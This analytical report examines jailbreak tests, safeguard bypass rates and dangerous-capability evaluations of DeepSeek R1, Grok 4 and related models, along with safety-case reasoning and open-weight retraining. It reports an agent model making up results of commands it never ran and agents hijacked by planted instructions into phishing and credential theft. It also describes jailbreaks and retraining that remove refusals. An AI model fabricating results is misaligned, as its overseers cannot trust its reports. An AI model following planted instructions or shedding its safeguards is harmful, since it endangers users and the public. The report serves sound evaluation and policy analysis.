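Zhu and colleagues' strongest automated attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. The researchers recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. This finding is more credible because Anthropic has little to gain from it. It weakens one argument for dismissing jailbreak tests of advanced models, which is that the answers will be poor.

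### When a jailbreak is evidence of ability

If a jailbreak gets an expert-level answer from a model, and the answer wasn't luck, the model can perform at least that well. The jailbreak may reduce the quality of the answer, so the model's real ability is probably higher.

Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting still outscored an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions. Anthropic had already put Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 protections, so someone who saw only the jailbroken scores could have inferred that Opus 4.6 was at least as capable as Sonnet 4.5 on those questions and probably needed the same protections. This inference depends on the number of correct answers, not the number of refusals.

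A low score would be much weaker evidence, because the model might lack the ability or the attack might have damaged its answers, as in the mathematics tests. Jailbreak results can therefore help show that a model has reached a threshold, but they can't show that it hasn't.

For a jailbreak to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, someone with the right expertise must check that the answer is correct. Nikolić and colleagues point out that people without substantial knowledge of the subject struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work, and that a model used as a judge may lack that knowledge too. The information must also be hard to find elsewhere, and it must help the attacker with something that would otherwise stop them. A correct account of a chemical's well-known effects doesn't meet these last two conditions.

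Testers must also avoid giving the model credit for luck. A model that guesses at random among four possible answers will choose the right one at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). A tester with the answer key could count this as a success, but an attacker would have ten answers and no way of knowing which was right. To measure ability, testers need to know how often a single answer is correct, or how well the attacker could pick out the correct one.

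The 2025 tests of R1 and Grok 4 did little to show whether either model had crossed a capability threshold, because Cisco, Enkrypt AI and NeuralTrust did not establish that the harmful answers they counted were correct. Their published answers therefore show only that the models have at least a low level of ability, and a higher attack success rate would not have shown more. One answer that an expert found correct and original would have been more informative than 50 unchecked answers.

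### What weak safeguards let outsiders test

Weak safeguards make it easier for outside researchers to test a model without the developer's help. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can break cryptographic schemes, could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the tests. It could evaluate Claude Mythos 5 only because of a collaboration with researchers at Anthropic. The researchers tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, without such an arrangement.

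GLM-5.2 broke 65.3% of the schemes in the main part of the test, compared with 85.7% for Mythos 5 and between 73.5% and 75.5% for the other three models. These rates measure ability directly, because the researchers counted a scheme as broken only if the model produced a working attack in at least one of two runs. Refusals by GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 left the researchers with no results for those models, so the test doesn't show whether they are better or worse at breaking codes than GLM-5.2.

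Independent tests are especially useful when a developer publishes little. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no public information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. They noted that developers have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find, so outside evaluators may deserve more trust. But outside evaluators often can't use the newest models before release, and companies seldom run one another's private tests.

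Nikolić and colleagues recommend that developers give researchers a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which a developer can do without weakening the public version. Researchers would then not need jailbreaks, or have to guess how much a jailbreak had reduced the model's accuracy. They don't need the developer's permission for an open-weight model such as R1, because they can download a copy, retrain it to stop refusing, and give it the same kinds of tests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use on their own models.

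## What is known about the dangerous capabilities of R1 and Grok 4?

R1 was probably not capable enough to add a serious new danger. Anthropic, METR and the US government each tested it, and none found abilities beyond those of existing models, although two of the three found that it refused very little. The danger from Grok 4 is harder to judge, because it scored well above human experts on virology knowledge in xAI's own tests and nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of those scores. Neither DeepSeek nor xAI reported whether its model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

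### Anthropic's tests of R1

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what seven developers had reported about their leading models. It listed more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations of Claude Opus 4 by Anthropic, but "None" for R1. The first public evidence about R1 in these fields therefore came from a competitor.

Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model had done about the worst of any the company had tested, in that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

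Amodei implied that R1 could produce some information that is hard to find elsewhere, which is a claim about its ability. He also said that it did nothing to withhold the information, which is a claim about its refusals. Only the second claim explains the poor rating. He did not say that R1 knew more about biological weapons than other models did, though listeners could easily have concluded that. He did not give a score or the number of questions.

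Amodei did not consider R1 dangerous. "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," he said, though he thought models might become so later that year or the next. He also said that releasing a model's weights is not a concern if the model isn't very powerful.

Anthropic gave more detail in September, when Jack Clark, a co-founder who heads its policy work, answered written questions from members of the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He wrote that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". He added that they often complied with harmful requests, including requests about biological weapons.

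Clark's answers also covered R1-0528, an update DeepSeek released in May 2025. It lagged the leading US models by about six months in most of the areas Anthropic tested. It was better at cybersecurity than the original R1 but generally behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February. In biology it was about as capable as the original R1.

The only count Clark gave was of refusals. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528 and two Claude 4 models. Specialists had rated all the questions as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, and the Claude models refused 13 and 12. Chance alone would produce gaps this large about 3% of the time or less, so the difference is probably real. But the Claude models also answered about half of the questions, although Haley Stevens, the congresswoman who had raised the subject, had assumed that Claude consistently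 refuses such requests. Clark did not report how many answers were correct for any of the models.

R1 rarely refused to answer, so Anthropic's finding about its ability is unlikely to be an underestimate.

Anthropic's findings also warrant caution because the company has not published the questions or scores, and it was urging Congress to tighten controls on chip exports to China. An alarming result would have supported that argument, but so would a large US lead, which Clark attributed partly to DeepSeek's shortage of chips, so it is hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would have pushed its findings. The phrase "materially new" also compares R1 with the tools people already had, so R1 could have given an attacker some help without that help being materially new.

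### R1 as an autonomous agent

Some thresholds concern what a model can do by itself, such as carrying out a cyberattack or speeding up AI research. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025) covers these abilities. METR tested R1 on 76 tasks that required it to plan, run commands on a computer and react to the results. The tasks take human experts between five minutes and eight hours each.

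METR ran R1 at least five times on nearly every task, using software that had the model propose several commands, score them and carry out the best one. The researchers then fitted a curve relating R1's chance of success to the time experts needed for a task, and used it to estimate the task length at which R1 would succeed half of the time.

METR estimated that R1 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take humans slightly over 35 minutes. R1 did a little better than OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024 and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's V3 reached just under 33 minutes, so R1's extra training in reasoning hardly helped it as an agent. On a separate set of six AI research problems, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile when METR allowed it 16 hours per problem. METR found no strong evidence that R1 could commit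 cyberattacks or copy itself and survive without human help.

METR designed all the tasks to be easier than a real attack, so a model that fails them probably lacks dangerous abilities of this kind, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

The 35-minute figure could still understate what R1 can do. METR spent less than a week adapting its software to R1 and saw clear gains in that time. R1 sometimes made up the results of commands it had never run, and it was bad at recovering from its mistakes. METR thought some basic further training as an agent could improve it significantly. METR tested R1 only as DeepSeek had released it, but anyone with the weights can attempt that training.

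OpenAI considered the risk that malicious users would retrain gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company adversarially fine-tuned a version to simulate this, then tested it on hacking challenges of high-school, college and professional difficulty, with a Linux computer and common attack tools. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of R1.

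### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models, ran the broadest outside test. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025, under a presidential plan that directs CAISI to assess Chinese models. CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and a later DeepSeek model, V3.1, with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

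V3.1 was the best of the three DeepSeek models, but the best US model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more, and narrower on tests of knowledge, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

In separate tests of safeguards, CAISI found that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 is presumably no more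 secure.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the underlying scores, which the table combines with NIST's jailbreak result.

| Measure | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software faults fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63% to 67% |
| Malicious requests answered under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
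| Attempts to steal login codes when hijacked | 37% (R1) | 4% |

One evaluator found that DeepSeek's models had both lower ability and weaker safeguards. The jailbreak rates alone would make them look much more dangerous than GPT-5, while the hacking scores alone would make them look much less dangerous.

The jailbreak comparison is uneven. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from their weights and not through the companies' services. This can only be true of the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. DeepSeek's models would therefore have run without the filter on DeepSeek's website, while the closed US models may have kept theirs. If so, the filters would explain part of the gap between 94% and 8%.

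Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that CAISI found no malicious behaviour, only models that are easier to jailbreak, and that it tested no older US models for comparison. The lack of older models matters for the ability scores, because GPT-5 came out almost seven months after R1, and part of the gap reflects that difference in date rather than the developer. METR's comparison with models from late 2024 is a fairer measure of R1's abilities relative to other models when DeepSeek released it.

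Cheating could explain only part of the gap in hacking scores. CAISI read the records of its Cybench runs to see whether any model had looked up a solution online. NIST reports three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if each of the three had added one solved task out of 40 to GPT-5's score, they would account for 7.5 points of its 34-point lead over V3.1.

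CAISI's benchmarks covered software, cybersecurity, question-answering, mathematics and safety. None appears to have tested whether a model could help with a biological weapon, so Anthropic's brief statements remain the main public evidence about R1 on that subject.

### DeepSeek's later models

R1's results are weak evidence of what its successors can do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) describes V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested, about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance and included non-public ones, found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5.

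To calculate the lag, CAISI borrowed a method from the scoring of exams, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The probability is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI converted the results to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

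The difference was larger than average in hacking. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of 285 difficult challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI reported no test of V4 Pro's safeguards, but FAR.AI's low-skill attackers got past them in nearly every attempt. V4 Pro, which is roughly as capable as GPT-5, was therefore about as easy to jailbreak as R1.

CAISI has also changed how it compares models. NIST reports that in a later evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models so that filters could not lower their scores.

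### xAI's capability tests of Grok 4

Most of the evidence on Grok 4 comes from xAI, which removed the model's safeguards before running the capability tests reported in its model card. The table shows the results, with human expert scores where xAI quotes them.

| Test | What it measures | Business interface | Consumer apps | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
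| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| WMDP, biology | Knowledge relevant to weapons | 87% | 88% | not given |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge relevant to weapons | 83% | 85% | not given |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowledge relevant to attacks | 79% | not reported | not given |
| CyBench | Solving 40 hacking challenges unaided | 43% | not reported | not given |
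| MakeMeSay | Manipulating another model into saying a codeword | 12% | not reported | not given |

xAI called biology its area of highest concern and described Grok 4's results on the first two tests as superhuman. It also cautioned that a high score indicates greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

The caution is fair about what such tests measure, which is knowledge. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with leading AI models completed no more of the core tasks than novices with only the internet. Nevertheless, xAI cites research in the same card to argue that advanced models significantly lower the barrier to making biological weapons, and it gives Grok 4's biology ability as the reason for its biological weapons filters.

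xAI's comparison of Grok 4 with expert virologists uses scores from different sets of questions. The full test has 322 questions covering visual and practical knowledge, according to SecureBio, which helped create it. xAI used only the questions without images, but the experts' 22.1% includes questions with images. On the full test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. SecureBio later recorded 52.0% for a model that was still awaiting release, the highest score it had seen. Grok 4's 60% and 71% could mean that it was better than both models, or that the questions without images are easier for AI models.

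xAI does not explain why Grok 4 scored 11 points higher on virology in the consumer apps than on the business interface. The apps may have let the model search the web, although the test's designers tried to write questions that people can't answer by searching.

Grok 4 stands out less on the other biology and chemistry tests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, covers models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. It reports that four models, including OpenAI's small o4-mini, beat human experts on BioLP-Bench, and that scores on WMDP's chemistry questions varied little between models. Ho and Berg's objection to tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures also applies to BioLP-Bench.

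Grok 4's 43% on CyBench doesn't show how its hacking ability ranks against that of other models. GPT-5 scored at most 40% on the benchmark in Concordia AI's tests but 74% in CAISI's. The testers probably gave the models different tools and different amounts of time or computing, and these choices affected scores by more than the gap between many models. For the same reason, Grok 4's score can't be compared directly with the 40% that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V3.1.

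### The unnamed cyber test

xAI based its conclusion about cyber risk on something else. It reports that "third-party testing" found Grok 4's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack to be below that of a human professional. The card does not name the tester, describe the tasks or give a score.

xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons, but it relied on this test to decide that Grok 4's ordinary refusal policy was enough for hacking, because current models were much weaker than professionals. A model could be weaker than a professional and still help a novice considerably.

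xAI did not test Grok 4 on radiological or nuclear weapons at all. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to have learned it, and that they monitor the materials closely. The vague answer on nuclear weapons that the forum tester got from Grok 4 fits this argument, but a test with specialists would have been a better basis for the decision.

### Outside tests of Grok 4

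Concordia AI's monitoring comes closest to an independent capability test of Grok 4. It scores models' capabilities and safeguards separately for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. Its summary reports a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk across the Grok family but gives no scores for Grok 4.

The refusal result that xAI publicised for Grok 4.6 came from an independent analysis by LatchBio, a biology software company. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the analysis also covered how well Grok 4.6 can detect and characterise emerging pathogens. The analysis appeared more than a year after Grok 4's release and does not show what Grok 4 could do.

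Grok 4 refused very few requests in July 2025, so outside researchers could have tested its virology knowledge, but none of the firms that ran jailbreak tests on it published a biology score.

### Comparison with other developers' models

Without a threshold finding for either model, R1 and Grok 4 can be compared with models for which the developer did make one. The comparison is fairly reassuring for R1. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that Anthropic was still operating at ASL-2, one level below the ASL-3 protections it later gave Claude Opus 4. R1 was about level with o1-preview in METR's tests, and Anthropic placed R1-0528 about six months behind the leading models in most areas. If the same lag held in biology, R1-0528 was about as capable there as the best models of late 2024, and Anthropic had not considered its own models of that period dangerous enough for ASL-3.

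By contrast, comparison with other models suggests that Grok 4 may have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, the month xAI released Grok 4, and Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 two months earlier. Grok 4's virology scores were at least in the range of the best models of that period. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and rely on safeguards in response.

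These comparisons suggest that nobody could rule out a dangerous level of biological ability in Grok 4. This matters because Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections when it couldn't rule out such ability in that model. The comparisons don't show that Grok 4 had crossed OpenAI's or Anthropic's threshold. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and act on a user's behalf, so its rating may reflect more than its knowledge.

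A high virology score does not by itself show that a model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the experts on the full Virology Capabilities Test, and it came out before OpenAI rated any model High in biology. OpenAI evidently wanted more evidence than a score above the experts' before giving that rating, and such scores are most of what xAI has published about Grok 4's dangerous capabilities.

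## When do weak safeguards make a model more dangerous?

Weak safeguards add serious danger only if the model could give serious help with causing harm. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't undermine a developer's argument that a model can be released because it lacks dangerous abilities. A jailbreak can undermine the case for release when the developer accepts that the model may have such abilities and relies on safeguards to contain them, as xAI did with Grok 4's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. DeepSeek made neither argument for R1, and because R1's weights are public, anyone can retrain it to stop refusing.

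### Two arguments for releasing a model

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer can make for an AI system's safety. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system, though it could do serious harm, reliably behaves as intended, for example by resisting jailbreaks. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

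The safeguards argument is that a model is safe to release because its safeguards block the serious help it could give with causing harm. It combines control and trustworthiness, since filters and account monitoring are control measures, while refusals are part of the model's own behaviour.

Clymer and colleagues explain how to build an inability argument. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists the ways someone could use the system to cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted it, as when its weights are public. The team then designs proxy tasks that a system must be able to do if it can carry out the real plans. The developer trains the system specifically to do these tasks and finds that it still fails.

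The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out the system's abilities and that the system will remain incapable as it changes after release. The red team must also be about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous plans, which is hard to prove because attackers may combine the model with software that the team never considered.

This argument doesn't depend on refusals, because the red team assumes an unrestricted system. R1 could therefore answer all of Cisco's requests and still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. A jailbreak would count against the argument only if a verified answer showed the ability the developer had ruled out.

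A safeguards argument is much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A jailbreak can defeat it if the model could give serious help with the subject of the request, the attack gets past all the safeguards on the finished product, and the people those safeguards are meant to stop could carry out the same attack. A jailbreak of a model tested without the product's other safeguards, or one that produces a rude poem, doesn't meet all three conditions.

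Testing can also make safeguards look better than they are. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. Some inputs are too rare to come up in testing but do come up once many people use the system.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would first argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities, then have to replace that argument as the models crossed dangerous-capability thresholds and the stakes rose. For biology, the change came within a year. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, dates it to the three months before late August 2025. He thought the companies' own test reports did not support their earlier claim that their models lacked dangerous abilities.

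### A worked example

A simple formula shows why the two arguments respond so differently to a jailbreak:

expected extra successes = misuse attempts × share answered × added chance of success

Uplift is how much a model's answer adds to a person's chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to use a model to carry out a serious attack. Model A answers all of them but tells them little that they could not look up, so its uplift is only 0.0001 (one in 10,000). Model B refuses 99% of them, but its uplift for each person it answers is 0.05 (one in 20).

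| Model | Attempts | Share answered | Added chance of success | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no working safeguards | 1,000 | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| B, safeguards working | 1,000 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| B, no working safeguards | 1,000 | 100% | 0.05 | 50 |

In a jailbreak test, A would have a jailbreak rate of 100% and B a rate of 1%, although B is five times as dangerous even with its safeguards working. B would be as safe as A only if it answered 0.2% of attempts or fewer. Perfect safeguards on A would prevent 0.1 successes, while losing the safeguards on B would add 49.5.

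The formula counts one attempt per person. If everyone made 60 independent attempts, about 45% would get an answer from B, and the expected number of extra successes would rise from 0.5 to about 23.

The formula also assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than the rest. If that 1% were unusually capable and B's answers added 0.2 to their chance of success, the total would be 2 instead of 0.5. A jailbreak that makes the answers worse would lower the total.

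An attack success rate is at best an estimate of the share of harmful requests that a model will answer. OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025), an entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, classes the July jailbreak of Grok 4 as an incident and not a hazard, because the documented successes indicated "realized harm rather than hypothetical risk". But the people who obtained instructions from Grok 4 were security researchers who had no intention of using them, so the test showed that the model would answer, while the harm was still hypothetical.

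### xAI's 1-in-20 criterion

xAI used both arguments for Grok 4, depending on the subject. For nuclear and radiological weapons it argued inability without running any proxy tasks. For cyberattacks it also argued inability, and cited outside tests in which its models had to find and combine many security flaws in sequence.

For biological and chemical weapons, xAI relied on safeguards. It worked with outside experts to identify five critical steps at which its models should not give detailed information or substantial help. Broadly, these are planning an attack, getting around supply controls, obtaining dangerous agents, understanding what makes a pathogen more harmful, and doing the laboratory work. Filters check conversations for these subjects and return a brief refusal when they detect them.

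xAI's framework allowed release only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. A good test of refusals on those subjects would therefore have been direct evidence about whether xAI should release the model, though it would have been nearly irrelevant to an argument that the model was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities.

The criterion limits only the answer rate, which is one factor in the formula. If model B answered exactly 5% of attempts, the expected number of extra successes would be 2.5. If a later model also answered 5% but added 0.2 to each person's chance of success, the expected number would be 10. Under a fixed limit, the danger can grow as models improve, so the limit would need to tighten as their ability increases. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators accept lower probabilities for more severe outcomes.

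If a model answers none of the test queries, the developer needs at least 59 of them, chosen at random, to be 95% confident that the true answer rate is below 1 in 20. xAI did not state in the framework how many queries its set contained.

xAI published no result on restricted queries for Grok 4. The nearest figures are for a later model, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November. They give the share of restricted queries that the input filter failed to block.

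| Restricted queries | Missed when asked plainly | Missed under prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The filter alone missed fewer than 1 in 20 plain queries. Under prompt injection, it missed 1 in 5 in biology and more than 1 in 10 in chemistry. The whole product may have done better, because the model could still refuse a query that the filter let through, but xAI did not report a combined rate. Whether Grok 4.1 met the criterion under attack therefore depends on how often the model itself refused, and on whether the criterion covered attacks. xAI described this filter as new and more robust, so Grok 4's original filter probably missed more.

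In the same card, xAI disclosed that its earlier cards had reported answer rates on its general set of harmful requests as if they covered six languages, when it had evaluated only the English requests. The near-zero rates for Grok 4 are therefore English results. When xAI ran the full set on Grok 4.1, the version that reasons before replying answered 7% of plain requests, and the version that replies directly answered 5%. These figures don't breach the 1-in-20 criterion, which applies to the restricted set, but they show that Grok 4's rates across all six languages could have been well above those reported.

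The rates were lower with a jailbreak added, at 2% and 0%, but the test may have left out requests that Grok 4.1 already answered. xAI describes it as measuring whether an attack made the model answer requests it would previously have refused. The lower rates therefore probably don't mean that jailbreaks made the model safer.

The outside tests of Grok 4 in July 2025 mostly covered other subjects, as the table shows.

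| Test | Requests | Overlap with xAI's restricted subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Forum tester | Two nerve agents, plague bacteria, an opioid, nuclear weapons, propaganda, suicide | Close for the nerve agents and plague |
| NeuralTrust | An incendiary weapon, an illegal stimulant, a toxin | Possible for the toxin only |
| SplxAI | Planted instructions and unpublished safety tests | None for the planted instructions, unknown for the rest |
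| Promptfoo | 39 categories, including weapons | A small part at most |

None of the three security firms published results for a query set like xAI's. NeuralTrust's success rate on the toxin comes closest, but it covers one target and an unknown number of attempts.

The forum tester's requests in *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* fit much better. Grok 4 answered all three requests on restricted subjects. If it answered only 5% of such requests, it would answer all three in about one of every 8,000 tests. This assumes that the post left out no refusals on these subjects and that xAI's set contained similar requests.

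The tester's results also came before xAI published the criterion in August. The only later evidence is a single nerve agent request that still worked, which can't show that a model has exceeded a limit of 1 in 20. In a test with 1,000 restricted queries, the criterion would have allowed up to 49 answers.

xAI (2025) kept the criterion in the December version of its framework, but xAI (2026) dropped it from the version that took effect on 30 June. The company now describes setting acceptance criteria for each risk, with a safety margin, and reaching an overall judgement from all the evidence. This allows it to consider more than a refusal rate, but outsiders no longer have a number to compare with their own results.

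In its 2026 framework, xAI also changes its position on cyberattacks, writing that frontier models working as agents can provide "meaningful uplift" in several stages of an attack. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier inability argument, and the company describes refusal training, filters and monitoring as its protections. Jailbreak tests that ask Grok for hacking help therefore matter more to xAI's case in 2026 than in 2025.

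### The argument over "brand safety"

The forum tester's post started a dispute about whether refusals matter. One commenter found it odd that Elon Musk, who had warned about AI risk for years, had produced such a model. Another objected that people should not confuse the causes of existential risk with "brand safety", or protection against embarrassing output. This commenter held that the safety of a current AI system depends mainly on how capable it is, and that training a model not to say ugly things would have almost no bearing on whether a later version could "disempower and kill everyone".

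A third participant agreed that raw capability mattered more, but saw Grok 4's answer about a nerve agent as a sign of negligence at xAI. Another participant replied that a company can't be negligent for leaving out a measure with no meaningful effect.

The third participant's side gained a better argument once xAI published the Grok 4 model card. An update in the thread under *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* pointed out that xAI was relying on safeguards, not on the model's inability to help, to prevent biological and chemical misuse. If those safeguards didn't work, the company had failed at a basic safety measure it had attempted, and either didn't understand this or was lying about it. Another comment said that xAI would have inspired more confidence by admitting that its protections against misuse were theatre, but that this was not its position.

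The two sides were partly discussing different dangers. The "brand safety" commenter was worried about AI systems that escape human control, and a refusal to discuss nerve agents does little to prevent that. The update was about people misusing a model, where capability and weak safeguards multiply each other's effects. Capability determines how many extra successes a failure of the safeguards allows, which is 49.5 for model B and none measurable for model A. The commenter was right that capability comes first, but that is a reason to take weak safeguards on a capable model more seriously.

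xAI's launch of Grok 4 looks worse in this light. The tester first reported filters on chemical and biological subjects on 15 July, six days after the release. If xAI already believed in July that Grok 4 needed those filters, it either released the model without them or released it with filters that the tester did not notice. If it reached that conclusion only in August, it had released the model before finishing the assessment on which its safety argument depended.

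### Open weights and retraining

An argument that safeguards prevent misuse also depends on keeping attackers from getting the model's weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes misuse through a company's service, where the company can enforce safeguards, from misuse by someone who has the weights and can easily disable the safeguards. xAI claimed that its security could stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". Stein-Perlman considered this very implausible and noted that xAI had offered no justification.

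An attacker who stole a closed model would escape any filter that runs separately from it, but the refusals trained into its weights would remain, at least until the attacker retrained it. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, while the other models it analysed relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation.

R1's weights are public, so a user can download them and train the model on further examples until it stops refusing. DeepSeek cannot prevent this or withdraw the copy. Even if R1 had refused all 50 of Cisco's requests, its safeguards would have protected the public very little against a determined user with some technical skill.

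A developer worried about such users therefore needs an inability argument if it releases a model's weights. Several organisations have tested R1, but the public evidence covers only part of what Clymer and colleagues ask for.

| Step in an inability argument | Public evidence on R1 |
|---|---|
| Set tasks that a dangerous system could do | Anthropic's questions on biological weapons, METR's 76 agent tasks and the US government's hacking challenges |
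| Train the system to do those tasks | No published attempt |
| Show that the testing brings out its full ability | METR spent less than a week adapting its software and expected further training to help |
| Show that it will stay incapable after release | Nobody can guarantee this, because users can keep retraining the model and adding tools |

OpenAI attempted the second step when it adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss. In the model card, it concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach its High level in biology or hacking. It also found that existing open-weight models came close to matching the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

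OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, but it designed this test so that the conclusion would hold without those refusals. The study is still limited because OpenAI ran it and judged the results, and because better training methods or tools could later make the same weights more capable. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking safety cases and revoke approval when new evidence undermines them, but revoking approval would not remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

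### What refusals still do in an open model

The argument from retraining can be overstated, because most people use a model without modifying it. Someone who uses R1 through a website or an app can't retrain it, so its default refusals stay in place. Even someone who runs a private copy may not know how to retrain it or want to spend the time.

The effect on risk could be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model B's weights were public, it refused every harmful request as released, and only 10 of the 1,000 people who wanted to misuse it managed to remove the refusals. The expected number of extra successes would be 0.5 instead of 50, so the refusals would have prevented 99% of the harm even though anyone could remove them in principle.

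This benefit is easily lost, because one skilled person can retrain the model to remove its refusals and publish the result, and everyone else then only has to download that copy. The people who go to the trouble are also likely to be the most determined attackers, and possibly the most competent. A developer has good reason to train refusals into an open-weight model, but if the model has dangerous abilities, the developer can't safely rely on those refusals to justify releasing it.

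For a model as weak as A, the same refusals would prevent less than 0.1 extra successes. Judging by Anthropic's tests, R1 was much closer to A than to B in biology. Cisco's result therefore adds little to estimates of the risk of mass harm from R1, however much the model's defaults matter.

### Harms that need no threshold

Refusals can also prevent harms that capability thresholds don't cover. These thresholds concern catastrophes, and xAI, for example, focused its framework on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But many people use chatbots when they are distressed, and a reply that encourages self-harm could hurt one of them even if it gives nobody an expert's skills.

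Participants in the forum thread disagreed about this too. The "brand safety" commenter thought it was slightly better for the model to answer such questions directly, and doubted that the answer in the post would seriously harm anyone. Another participant considered the easy access to self-harm material the strongest concern in the results, because vulnerable users could get worse after seeing it, and resistance to jailbreaks would at least make it somewhat harder to reach.

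The second view is more convincing. The first judges the danger by whether the information is new, but a person in crisis usually doesn't lack information. The reply matters because it can encourage harm or direct them towards help, and even a model without advanced abilities can get that wrong.

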